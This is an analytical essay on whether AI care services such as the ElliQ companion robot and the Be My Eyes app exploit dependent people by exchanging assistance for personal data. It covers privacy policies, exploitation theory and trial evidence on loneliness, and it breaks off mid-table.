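# When AI services trade care for personal data from dependent people

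## What is exchanged, and why it might be exploitation

Companion robots, home monitors and AI assistants now help care for people who are old, disabled or ill. They remind people to take medicine, talk with them, and alert a relative or nurse when something seems wrong. To do this they have to collect personal data, which the companies that run them can often use for their own purposes. When a provider gives assistance and obtains data it can use in this way, the arrangement is called a care-for-data exchange. Both sides may gain from it, but the provider can still take unfair advantage of the person receiving care, since someone who needs help every day is in a poor position to negotiate the terms.

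### One robot and four parties

Jan Worrell lives alone near the end of the Long Beach Peninsula in Washington State. After her husband died, she sometimes went several days without seeing anyone. In the spring of 2023, local firefighters set up a machine on the coffee table beside her recliner. Saslow (2026), in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, describes the device, ElliQ, as something like a small reading lamp with a tablet and a camera. It starts conversations unprompted. Before it speaks, its software uses sensor readings and stored data about her habits and earlier conversations to score how likely she is to respond, from 0 to 100. Then it picks a health goal, such as sleep or medication, and a personal memory to open with. Dor Skuler, who co-founded the company behind ElliQ, told a group of investors that the robot might, for example, ask about the stomach ache that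 kept a user awake earlier in the week, when she was worrying about a friend. Asking such a caring question depends on having stored data about the user's illness, sleep and worries.

ElliQ's newer features also monitor the person's health. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* lists, among others, a running estimate of how well the person manages daily tasks, a fall-risk assessment, and an alert to clinicians when the person's condition seems to have changed. The data behind these features are intimate, and Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the contents of conversations (in text, audio or video), sleeping habits, diagnoses and prescriptions.

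Worrell is the dependent person in this exchange. A dependent person is someone who needs regular help with daily life because of age, disability or illness, whether or not they can make their own decisions. At 85, Worrell is a borderline case, since she still drives to her yoga class and carries her own groceries up twelve stairs. The Washington residents who can now get ElliQ through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, clearly fit the definition, because they must already belong to a long-term care programme. The dependent person gives information and a good deal of time and attention. In return she gets company and prompting, and perhaps a longer stay in her own home. The longer stay is what matters most to Worrell, who told her doctor that one of her last goals was never to live anywhere else.

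The provider, here the Israeli start-up Intuition Robotics, supplies the device and its software in exchange for data and a subscription fee. Often someone other than the user pays the fee. Worrell paid nothing because a regional nonprofit covered the cost of about $700 a year. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that families who buy the robot themselves pay a $250 initiation fee and then at least $40 a month, though some public agencies provide it free.

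A public agency, an insurer or a relative usually pays for the service, and these payers may want something besides the user's happiness. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to change its story to "the good that it does for a health plan or a payer", which meant building many new features. In *Turning trusted relationships into better health support*, a pitch to healthcare organisations, Intuition Robotics offers real-time reports on members' wellbeing and early signs of change in mood, sleep, pain or activity. Such a payer is partly buying the user's trust in the machine, since people tell a companion more than they tell a questionnaire.

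Finally, a relative, guardian or attorney may act as a proxy, deciding for the dependent person or with them. Intuition Robotics does not intend ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment, so most of its users can presumably agree to the terms themselves. Relatives can still use an app to follow how much the person engages with the robot, set care goals and receive updates, as Intuition Robotics announced when Washington approved the Medicaid payments. Other devices give relatives a central role. Longreads (2026) summarises an account by a writer, Blum, who used a monitoring system called Sensi to record his 86-year-old father at home, including his coughs and toilet flushes. Blum asked for his father's consent but was left unsure whether his father could really understand what he was agreeing to.

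One relative can easily be proxy and payer at once, and then it becomes unclear whom the machine serves. Intuition Robotics' developers argued over whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on the data. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, report that the team discussed this as a matter of "the AI's loyalty" and came down on the side of the user. (Two of the paper's authors, Skuler among them, work for the company.)

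### Care use and secondary use

Care uses of personal data are those that the assistance itself needs. ElliQ, for example, needs a record of a prescription to remind a person to take a pill, and it needs to detect through its camera and microphone that someone is there to determine whether to start a conversation. Any other use is a secondary use. Intuition Robotics' privacy policy allows it to use personal information to develop and expand its services, and to analyse its records to identify new customers. When Saslow visited, the company had already done something of the first kind, using anonymous data to analyse more than 100 relationships between users and their robots, and Skuler was telling investors how deep those relationships were.

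Whether something counts as care use or secondary use depends on what is done with the data, so the same data can fall into either category. For example, ElliQ can administer a short screening questionnaire for depression in conversation. It is care use if a nurse reads the answers and telephones, and secondary use if the health plan counts the completed questionnaire towards its quality ratings. Some uses are harder to classify, such as training a speech recogniser on Worrell's voice, which may make it more accurate for her next year. The training is still secondary use, because she would get tonight's reminder without it.

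Exploitation is mostly a question about secondary use, because a provider could give that use up. A pill reminder cannot work without a person's prescription list, however well-meaning the company is. But it would work just as well if the company did not use her data to find new customers. Her agreement to that use is therefore something she gives in exchange for the service, and the terms of an exchange can be unfair. Care use can also be exploitative, if a provider collects more data than the help requires and calls it care, or charges too much money.

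The argument that users' data fund a free service, which defenders of online advertising make against such complaints, fits ElliQ less well because somebody already pays $700 a year for it. The company might reply that what it learns from the data keeps the subscription price from being higher, but its policy includes no more expensive plan with fewer data uses. Anyone who disagrees with any of the terms may not use the service. Making a service available only to people who agree to data uses that the service does not need is called conditionality.

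The same policy does let people withdraw their consent and have their data deleted, with some legal exceptions, although the all-or-nothing clause suggests that they would have to give up the robot too. An executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company will never sell its customers' data, but it does allow itself to share anonymised information with partners, researchers and advertisers. In its code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues reprint in full, the company promises users "complete control over their personal data", which is hard to reconcile with terms that users can only accept or refuse.

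### Unfair advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. A chess player who seizes on an opponent's mistake takes advantage fairly, so this is not exploitation. The exploiter must also gain, or at least stand to gain, so an aide who insults a patient out of spite abuses her but does not exploit her.

Some exploitation is harmful, meaning that it leaves the victim worse off than if the exploiter had never come along. A con artist who befriends a widower to empty his bank account exploits him in this way. The wrong in such cases is easy to explain, and philosophers have given far more attention to mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves the exploited person better off than having no deal at all. If care-for-data exchanges exploit anyone, many of them are probably of this second kind, because their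 users like them. Worrell at first insisted that the robot was an "it", but she later told her yoga friends that she lived with "my robot", and when a storm cut the power she worried more about the robot than about the flooding.

In economics, the surplus from a deal is the total the parties gain compared with no deal, and each party's fallback is what they have if they refuse. Suppose the owner of an old television would take anything over $50 for it, and a buyer would pay up to $100. If they settle on $75, each is $25 better off, so the surplus is $50. If they don't deal, the owner still has his television and the buyer her money. Neither fallback is terrible, so neither party has to accept bad terms. Now suppose a worker's labour brings in $10 an hour, and the worker needs $2 an hour to subsist and has nowhere else to go. An employer can offer $3 and expect the worker to accept. The surplus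 is $8, and the employer gets $7 of it.

One party can exploit another even while getting the smaller share of the surplus from their exchange. In the standard example, a hiker is lost in the desert without water, and a stranger offers her his spare bottle for $1,000. He is honest about the bottle and the price, and she thinks it over, understands the offer, and pays. If she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to him, the surplus is about $1 million, and she gets 99.9 per cent of it. If exploitation were just a lopsided split of the surplus, she would have exploited him, even though he was the one who took advantage of her thirst.

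Part of the puzzle goes away once we specify what "better off" is compared with. The hiker is much better off than she would be with no deal, but if a fair price for the bottle were $5, she is $995 worse off than she would be with a fair deal. Theories disagree about what makes a price fair. On some, it depends on how the parties share the gain; on others, it depends on how they reached the deal or whether one of them treated the other with respect. Susser accepts more than one of these explanations in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*. In his view, the hiker is vulnerable because she lacks decent alternatives, and a seller who could offer the same benefit on better terms but refuses wrongs her, even though she agrees to the deal and gains from it.

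The care-for-data exchange resembles the hiker's, with help at home in place of the water and secondary use of data in place of the $1,000. Participants in a round table described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Autonomy and Privacy in Emerging AgeTech* saw older adults as making such a trade, accepting continuous monitoring in order to live independently for longer. Some differences make the care exchange look less exploitative than the hiker's. Worrell was not dying of thirst and could have refused the box the firefighters brought. Intuition Robotics had spent $60 million on the robot, and a company with costs to recover has a better claim to some of the gain than a stranger with a bottle to spare. Other differences make the exchange look more exploitative. The hiker knows what $1,000 is worth and pays once, whereas the people in ElliQ's pilot programmes interacted with their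 robots 41 times a day on average. They keep handing over data, with little means of judging what it is worth to the company.

Unfairness can also lie in the rules under which everyone deals, not just in a single deal between two parties. Each contract for a care robot might look tolerable by itself, even though families cannot afford human carers and every robot on the market comes with much the same data terms. The companies did not create the shortage of carers, any more than the stranger made the desert, but they may still profit from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the source of a person's vulnerability from the party that gains from it, and doubts that a social system can itself be an exploiter. The entry also raises a possibility from the philosopher Gabriel Wollner: a system may put a firm in a position where it must take unfair advantage of people to maximise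 its revenue, in which case criticising the firm will not achieve much.

### Privacy, deception and coercion

People who object to care technology more often object to spying, trickery or pressure than to exploitation. These wrongs often accompany exploitation, especially the harmful kind, but each can occur without it.

*Privacy.* For robots in the home, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) distinguishes control over personal data from respect for the norms of sensitive places, such as bedrooms, and from the right to refuse or pause a device. A robot that announces its owner's medication in front of a dinner guest violates her privacy but does not exploit her, because nobody profits. A provider can also exploit someone without violating her privacy. It may set terms that she accepts only because she has no other help, then use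 the data exactly as agreed, leak nothing and honour every request to pause.

*Deception.* Deception and exploitation can occur separately. A daughter who tells her father that the new monitor is a radio deceives him, but if she does it only so that someone will hear him fall, she doesn't take advantage of him. The stranger in the desert took advantage without lying. Intuition Robotics' code of ethics sensibly forbids the robot to pass itself off as human, but a robot that follows this rule can still come with an unfair contract.

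To coerce people is, roughly, to threaten to make them worse off unless they comply. A son who threatens to stop visiting unless his mother accepts a camera coerces her, even if he wants only her safety. The stranger makes no such threat, because he gives the hiker a new option and takes none away. Susser draws on the philosopher Chris Meyers to argue that if sellers like him do wrong, it is not by forcing anyone. But if the stranger had a duty to give her the water, telling her to pay or go without would be a threat on many accounts of coercion. This matters more for payers than for start-ups. A company that owes an old woman nothing makes her an offer, but a public agency that owes her care and will deliver it only through a device that harvests her data comes closer to making a threat.

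Suppose a provider has kept a dependent person's information confidential, told no lies and threatened no one. She is better off than she was, and she or her proxy has signed the agreement. What else must be true for the exchange to be fair?

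## What the services collect and who receives it

Whether a provider takes unfair advantage of a dependent person depends partly on how much of her data the care needs and who else receives it. A companion robot senses what a person says and does, and its software stores some of this to recognise and remember her. The software may infer her mood, her routines or a decline in her abilities from the stored record, and the provider may pass those inferences to relatives, clinicians and whoever pays for her care. The provider may also use the data for purposes other than her care. Care needs some sensing and usually some storage, but inference, sharing and other uses are harder to justify as necessary for care.

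### Sensing and storage

A companion robot can offer some comfort with very little personal data, but it needs more to give practical help such as reminders. *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots* compares several of these robots. For PARO, a robotic seal that comforts people in therapy, it lists only the robot's internal state and its responses to touch, sound and handling. ElliQ learns daily routines and keeps data on wellness and reminders.

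In *Balancing personalization and privacy*, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and researchers of socially assistive robots, which help people mainly by interacting with them, about the data that robots for older people collect. Half worked in industry and half in universities or research institutes, and 15 had technical backgrounds. Together they named 41 types of data, including sleep, grip strength, eye contact with the robot and time spent with family. They mentioned video recording and signs that a person accepted or rejected the robot most often, followed closely by facial recognition.

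Health made up 9 per cent of mentions, while the person's acceptance of the robot, including trust and satisfaction, made up 15 per cent. Developers apparently give at least as much attention to whether people like the robot as to their health. But the list mixes data that a working robot needs with data from research and testing, so it does not show what any one product collects. It also understates the volume, because a single type such as "health variables" can cover blood pressure, weight and medication, each measured every day. Mannheim and colleagues think there could be hundreds of separate variables.

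One product manager described a robot that saved whole conversations with the time of each remark. It also recorded how the user had slept, what she had eaten, and her son's name, telephone number and home. "Everything, everything, everything is saved," he said. Some of these data are about people who never agreed to a robot. Another interviewee, a researcher, described trying to capture data when families visited nursing homes at weekends and talked about the robot together.

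Much of this storage is useful for care, since a robot needs a memory to hold a caring conversation and has to tell apart the people in the room. A director at a robot company told Mannheim and colleagues that a robot without facial recognition "cannot be a social robot". But his company's robots recognise faces and speech on the machine and can work entirely offline. The company may therefore not need a copy of a user's face, even if the robot has to recognise it.

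### Accept everything or go without

Mannheim and colleagues describe a "personalization-data-storing paradox" for developers. Storing no data about a user protects her privacy and makes it easier to comply with the law, but it also prevents the robot from getting to know her. They sort robots into four categories by whether the robot stores personal data and whether it connects to the internet.

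| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores no personal data** | Easiest to make compliant, but cannot recognise the user or remember earlier sessions | Offers more activities and some playful personalisation, but only within a session |
| **Stores personal data** | Remembers the user within a controlled setting; the main worry is who has access to the robot | Remembers the user and works in many settings, with the most serious privacy and legal concerns |

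ElliQ belongs in the bottom right, because it needs Wi-Fi and Intuition Robotics keeps its data in the cloud. The categories are theoretical, and a manufacturer can move a robot from one to another by changing its settings. They also leave out what the provider does with the data. Of two robots that both store data and go online, one might use a conversation only to follow up the next morning, while the other also uses it to train a model. The paradox explains why a good companion needs a memory, but it doesn't justify the provider using that memory for its own ends.

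Developers nonetheless tended to make users accept all of the data collection or go without the product. A researcher and product manager said that people who would not agree to certain data collection were not good candidates for the product. The product manager whose robot saved everything said that users could not turn off particular kinds of collection. When he had the robot in his own home, he covered its camera with a piece of plastic made by the company. Yet he supposed that anyone who brings a robot with cameras into the house will "probably care less about privacy". Mannheim and colleagues point out that developers regard lonely people who need help as ideal users and then assume that these people do not mind being recorded.

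The interviewees considered it essential to involve older people in designing robots, but older people seemed to have had almost no say over the data. A researcher at a private company described an exception. A group of older visitors at first insisted that nothing should leave the robot, but after discussing the advantages, such as keeping a GP informed, they were willing to share data "as long as I can say which data goes to whom". This is one researcher's recollection of one group, but if it is typical, older people object less to sharing data than to having no control over it. Lavi, Turgeman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Co-designed Data Management Application for Care Robots Privacy and Usability Perspectives* that existing interfaces don't allow enough for personal preferences.

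Mannheim and colleagues recruited a small sample, partly through their own professional networks, and interviewed no users. Their study is therefore good evidence of how some developers think about data, including their unflattering views, but weak evidence of what older people want.

### What ElliQ infers and who sees it

A robot that talks to someone all day can assess her without appearing to. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that ElliQ can score how well a user manages daily tasks by asking about a trip to the market, and that it assesses fall risk using its camera and a balance test presented as a game. Its health alerts, which its maker compares to a car's "check engine light", can go to relatives as well as clinicians. The company's brochure for healthcare teams lists "communication cues" among the things ElliQ monitors. Changes in how a person talks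 or manages her shopping can be early signs of cognitive decline, although the company stresses that the robot does not make diagnoses.

Using an inference counts as care if someone acts on it for the person's benefit. It is less clear that this care requires sending the score for daily tasks to a payer. According to Oitzman and Demaitre, ElliQ's scores can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers, who could use them to plan more help. But Medicaid programmes also use functional criteria to decide who qualifies for support. If a payer used the scores this way, a user's cheerful answer about the market could count against her eligibility. Neither Oitzman and Demaitre nor the company describes such a use, but if it happened, a user chatting about her shopping would have little reason to suspect it.

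Payers are already involved on a large scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that New York's Office for the Aging gives some older people the robot free. Washington's Medicaid offer is also open to adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) reports an average of 60 interactions a day in a local pilot there. The company advertises its reports to healthcare organisations as a way to support more people without hiring staff, and quotes a manager at the health plan MetroPlus Health who likes that the robot is "there every day".

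Relatives receive information through the caregiver app and alerts. On its question-and-answer page, Intuition Robotics promises to share information with them only if the user explicitly instructs the robot to. But the health information annex to its privacy policy allows the company to tell relatives, friends or other designated contacts, without prior authorisation, whatever is directly relevant to their part in the person's care. An older woman who names her daughter as a contact for video calls may not realise that this also allows the company to share health information with her daughter.

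Berlinger and colleagues recommend keeping companion robots distinct from surveillance devices. The health features make that harder because the robot does its checks during friendly conversation.

### What the company may do with ElliQ's data

Intuition Robotics' public answers about privacy are more reassuring than its privacy policy, which it last updated in June 2025.

| | Question-and-answer page | Privacy policy |
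|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Only ElliQ has access to the information it collects | Service providers and certain other third parties may receive personal information |
| **Cameras** | Detect motion; otherwise work only for video calls and selfies | Records of interactions may include video |
| **Health privacy law** | The company is "HIPAA compliant" | The service is not subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but the company tries to follow its rules |
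| **Money** | The company will never monetise personal data | The company does not sell personal information, as California law defines a sale, but may share anonymised information with advertisers |

Some of these differences may be harmless. For example, the video might come only from calls and selfies, although the page's description of the cameras omits the newer balance tests. The claim about access is harder to defend. A user who believed that only the robot had her data would be mistaken, because the company stores it with outside cloud providers and may share it with its business partners and suppliers.

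The policy does not mention training AI models, but it lets the company use personal information to develop and improve the services, and that permission is broad enough to include training on what users say. Oitzman and Demaitre report that the company has used data from real interactions to improve how ElliQ talks to people.

ElliQ runs on several large language models, at least some of which come from outside suppliers. A supplier that hosts such a model would have to receive some of a conversation to answer it. The policy restricts ordinary service providers to helping Intuition Robotics deliver the service. But another clause covers vendors that also use the information "for their internal purposes" under their own privacy policies, and the company is to notify users of those policies. The policy doesn't name any of these vendors. Whether a user's words can train another company's model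 therefore depends on terms she would have to look up elsewhere.

Assaf Gad, chief strategy officer of Intuition Robotics, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company deletes data on request, encrypts information and separates identifying details from the rest. Users can also ask ElliQ to forget details. But if nobody asks for deletion, the company keeps personal information for at least six years after a person stops using the service, and may then keep it in anonymised form. *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) tells users to contact customer support for a factory reset before returning the robot, but when a user dies or moves to a nursing home, her family may return it without thinking about the data. The robot is on loan, and the company charges $1,500 if it is not returned in time, so families have a strong incentive to return it promptly but no such incentive to request the reset.

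Separating a name from a record does not make the record anonymous. The policy partly reflects this by treating any information as personal while it remains linked to an identifiable user. Conversations are especially difficult to anonymise because they contain identifying details. If a woman talks about her late husband, her street and her son's job, deleting her name does little to hide who she is.

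### Video from blind people

The same problem arises with video on the app Be My Eyes. People who are blind or have low vision use it to call a sighted volunteer, who looks through the phone's camera and tells them what is there. They can also send a photo to an AI service, Be My AI, for a description. Someone who wants to know which tin is the soup has to let the volunteer see the tin. The company also records the call, which isn't necessary for the volunteer to help.

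Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September, permits the company to license the recordings to others, including for-profit companies developing AI. The company may be paid for them, and it accepts that the law may count this as a sale of personal data. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) announced that Be My Eyes would supply it with video, and Be My Eyes (2026) announced in February that Meta would also train its models on video from the app. The announcement says that Meta will use the recordings to make its AI glasses and other technology more accessible, and also to help its models with "a number of general tasks", which is plainly secondary use.

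The first purpose is also secondary use, since a volunteer can read a label today without it, but it is easier to justify. Microsoft argues that AI trained on too little data from disabled people serves them badly. Blind people's pictures have unusual framing and lighting, and a model trained on many of them should describe the next one better. But the benefit goes to blind people as a group, and the person whose kitchen is in the video may get no particular benefit.

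Be My Eyes users can opt out of having their videos shared by sending an email, and they keep every part of the service. This kind of business can therefore run without making the service conditional on sharing data, which makes ElliQ's all-or-nothing terms look more like a choice. Be My Eyes also does not train models on what people send to Be My AI, including photos, forbids its AI supplier to do so, and deletes the queries after 60 days. But it keeps recordings of calls to volunteers indefinitely unless the blind user asks it to delete them.

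The opt-out works only for people who know about it, and Be My Eyes cannot recall a video it has already shared. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) is also harsher than the privacy policy. To use the app, people must grant the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and commercialise their videos, including their name, voice and likeness, and must waive their privacy rights in them. The terms tie this licence to the uses described in the privacy policy, but that policy opens by stating that it is not a contract, so the opt-out may not bind the company in the way the terms bind users.

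Be My Eyes removes identifying information from the data attached to a video and tries to screen out sensitive recordings, but warns that it cannot remove everything personal from the picture and sound. If a user films her post or a prescription, another company may receive the footage. The Be My Eyes policy advises people not to show volunteers their addresses, financial details or medicines, which are among the things a blind person living alone is most likely to need read to her. She also cannot easily check what else the camera has caught before she shares it.

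The policy leaves open whether people at Microsoft or Meta watch the recordings. It requires recipients, and anyone working for them on the same project, to keep the videos confidential, which suggests that contractors may handle them. The evidence of human review is stronger for Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, which some blind people use to find out what is around them. Workers at Sama, a company in Kenya that labelled data for Meta, told two Swedish newspapers that they had reviewed footage of people undressing and using the bathroom, and of visible financial information (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, they labelled and described the images and videos to train Meta's AI.

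This evidence comes from workers' accounts and a lawsuit rather than from Meta's own documents, and it concerns wearers in general. It does not show that the workers saw recordings from Be My Eyes. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta ended its agreement with Sama after the workers spoke out, and that regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reports that in September the company agreed to stop training on the glasses' visual data for people who opt out. A blind wearer who depends on the glasses loses much more than a sighted wearer by giving them up over those terms.

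### Data brokers and proven harm

The best-documented harm comes from data brokers, companies that compile and sell information about people. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that one of them, Epsilon, would pay $150 million to resolve a criminal fraud charge. Its employees had sold information on more than 30 million consumers to clients running mail frauds, many of which targeted older people. The company had used records of past purchases to predict who was likely to respond to a mailing. Such predictions are at least as useful to fraudsters as to honest retailers. Most of the settlement went to compensate victims.

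Data brokers also sell lists of ill people. For a 2023 Duke University report, Joanne Kim asked 37 brokers for data on people's mental health, and 11 were willing and able to sell it. This shows that a market exists, but not that any particular buyer harmed anyone.

Neither case involved data from a care robot or a visual-assistance app, but both show what could happen if such data reached the same market. A record of who is lonely, forgetful and trusting would be worth more to a fraudster than a list of past purchases. In its policy, Intuition Robotics rules out selling personal information, but if another company buys the business, the users' data go with it. The company promises only to notify users of the sale and any choices they may have. Be My Eyes reserves a similar right to transfer its users' data.

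A user who suffers harm might recover very little from the provider. As far as the law allows, ElliQ's terms limit the company's liability to the fees the user herself paid in the previous three months or one dollar, whichever is more. If a nonprofit pays for the subscription, as one did for Worrell, the limit would be one dollar.

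## What dependent people gain

Many dependent people who use AI care services are sure that they benefit, and controlled studies partly support them. Companion robots seem to make some lonely older people slightly less lonely, at least for a few weeks or months. The evidence that they relieve depression or improve memory or quality of life is much weaker.

### What controlled trials have found

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random who gets a robot, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the robot. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 such trials of robots that interact socially with patients, with 2,476 participants. The patients included nursing-home residents with dementia and autistic children, and the robots included the robotic seal PARO and small humanoids. Some control groups received ordinary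 care or were put on a waiting list. Others did a different activity for the same length of time or had a robot that was switched off.

Kim and Jeon pooled the results for seven outcomes. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, the behavioural and psychological problems that often come with dementia, showed a statistically significant improvement. On average, patients with a robot did better than those without one by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. But only six trials contributed to this result, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. The effect size was 0.20 for depression and 0.15 for quality of life, and both results were consistent with the robots making no difference. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use.

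Companion robots are mainly supposed to relieve loneliness, which was not one of the seven outcomes, and the results for it are better. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies of 1,083 older people and found an average effect size of 0.59 in the robots' favour. That is probably too high, because their statistical checks suggested that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and only eight of the 19 studies had a control group. The effect in those eight was larger, at 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take as a sign that more rigorous studies capture the benefit better. But the eight studies' results varied widely, and four of their 20 measurements came from a small study of a robotic cat in a Turkish hospital, which found an unusually large effect. Robots also helped people in institutions more than people in their own homes,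 where ElliQ is used.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a home trial of a talking robot, BOCCO emo, with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. About half had the robot for four weeks, and the others got nothing until the trial was over. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant, but Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a 7-point difference, the size they expected to be meaningful. Wellbeing also improved a little more with the robot, while depression and self-rated health did not change significantly.

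This result is hard to apply to ElliQ because people wrote what BOCCO emo said. Trained operators, working in shifts day and night, received each message and wrote a reply for the robot to speak. Murayama and Takase expect automated robots to work similarly, because users of those robots describe similar experiences, but they tested human contact relayed through a machine. They also excluded anyone certified as needing long-term care, so their participants were old and lonely but not dependent.

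Studies without a control group tend to overstate the robot's benefit, because people often sign up for help when they feel worst and would have improved a little anyway. If Murayama and Takase had measured only the robot group, they would have credited the robot with 3.7 points. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots, chatbots and voice assistants for older people without cognitive impairment, but it had to rely on before-and-after comparisons of this kind. It found effect sizes of 0.35 for loneliness and 0.46 for depression. Only one of its 17 studies used a large language model, and that study did not report the figures needed to include it in these averages. The averages therefore describe older devices, which hold much worse conversations than current ones.

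Longer studies are scarce. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, 30 of whom had an AI care robot. Those 30 improved more than the others on loneliness, social isolation and depression. Berlinger and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no long-term datasets on older people's use of AI tools existed yet. Researchers have measured the benefit only for weeks, but a person may hand over data for years to keep it.

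### New York's 95 per cent

ElliQ's best-known result, a figure of 95 per cent, is the share of users who said that the robot helped with their loneliness. New York State's Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics had announced that a pilot reduced loneliness by 95 per cent, as the trade publication Robotics 24/7 reported. But in Fortune (2023) the office's director, Greg Olsen, said that 95 per cent of users had reported a reduction. According to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), the office's own report found that 95 per cent called the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". The figure doesn't show how much less lonely users felt, since it counts a very slight improvement the same as a life-changing one.

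*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days. The office had given out more than 800 robots by the time of the announcement, so the sample was about an eighth of the users, and it left out anyone who had sent the robot back in the first month. A large majority of these continuing users credited the robot with helping them, but none of these accounts mentions a control group, so the result cannot show how lonely they would have been without it.

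Broadbent and colleagues also report a survey of users in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, some of whom were also in the New York sample. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered. Of those, 80 per cent agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, 74 per cent said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56 per cent said it helped them connect with other people. Skuler, Intuition Robotics' chief executive, co-wrote the paper. Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had mainly run the study.

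About half of those approached reported feeling less lonely, even if everyone who ignored the survey is counted as feeling no less lonely. But the people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't, and there was no control group (Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none). The robot also asked the survey questions itself, and some users may have been too polite to criticise it. Broadbent said the next step should be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

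### What users say

Averages can hide large gains for some people. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland, has chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, she credits ElliQ with helping her exercise more, remember her ten medications and meet new people. She is much closer to being dependent than anyone in the Tokyo trial, and the reminders may matter to her as much as the company. A magazine picks users with good stories, but if her experience is typical of people with her conditions, the loneliness trials miss much of what such people gain.

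Other users find the same features tiresome. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it is like having somebody living with him, but he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people saw robots that spoke unprompted as intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence.

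Large language models have not removed these problems. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) reports a study in which 17 older people in London tried such a robot in focus groups and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka had it at home for a week. Participants thought it could support lonely people, but they complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, and worried about privacy and about robots replacing human contact. Some would accept the robot if they could adjust and control it. The study was designed to assess this acceptance, not whether the robot made people less lonely.

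For home monitoring, the broadest evidence here also comes from users' own accounts. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 articles based on interviews, focus groups and similar methods to examine how wearables, smart-home sensors, robots and other devices affected six kinds of vulnerability, including physical decline, dependence on other people and threats to a person's dignity. The same device often eased one kind and worsened another. For example, wearable monitors helped people stay independent and in their own homes, but threatened their privacy and left some feeling controlled or watched.

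The review covers only research published before March 2022, and interviews cannot establish how many people have each experience. They are still useful here because they show what the same people gained and gave up. A woman whose sensors let her stop relying on her daughter is less vulnerable in one respect, but she now has to rely on a company that knows when she gets up at night.

### Better than what?

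How much a person gains from a device depends on what she would have had without it. Suppose a woman who lives alone scores 50 on the loneliness scale from the Tokyo trial. A robot would lower her score to 47, and a regular visitor would lower it to 40. If she would otherwise have no visitor, the robot makes her 3 points better off. But if a public agency stops sending a visitor because she now has the robot, she ends up 7 points lonelier than she was with the visitor.

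A trial whose control group gets nothing therefore makes the right comparison only for people who would otherwise get nothing. There are many such people, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that families are increasingly unable to afford home carers and nursing homes. Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ cannot replace human companionship, and Kim and Jeon recommend care robots only as an addition to human care. The risk that robots will replace human care comes more from payers, some of whom may buy them to look after more people without hiring staff.

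Users themselves might also withdraw from other people. Thalia Porteny, an ethicist at Columbia University, told The Star that in the worst case a robot could leave people not even wanting to see their friends. The Tokyo trial is somewhat reassuring because participants with the robot had about as much contact with friends and relatives as before. But four weeks is a short time for a friendship to lapse, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The trial also slightly supports the view, held by many ElliQ users, that a robot brings people together. Participants did not report meeting or calling others more often, but one said the robot gave her something to talk about with friends, and another enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through it.

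Broadbent told Demaitre that in earlier research, people were more likely to follow relaxation and exercise instructions from a robot than the same instructions on a tablet. If so, a robot's physical presence has a benefit that requires no more personal data than the tablet does.

### Which benefits need personal data

| Benefit | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|
| Comfort from a robot's touch and movement | Almost none |
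| Quizzes, virtual trips and exercise routines | Little or none |
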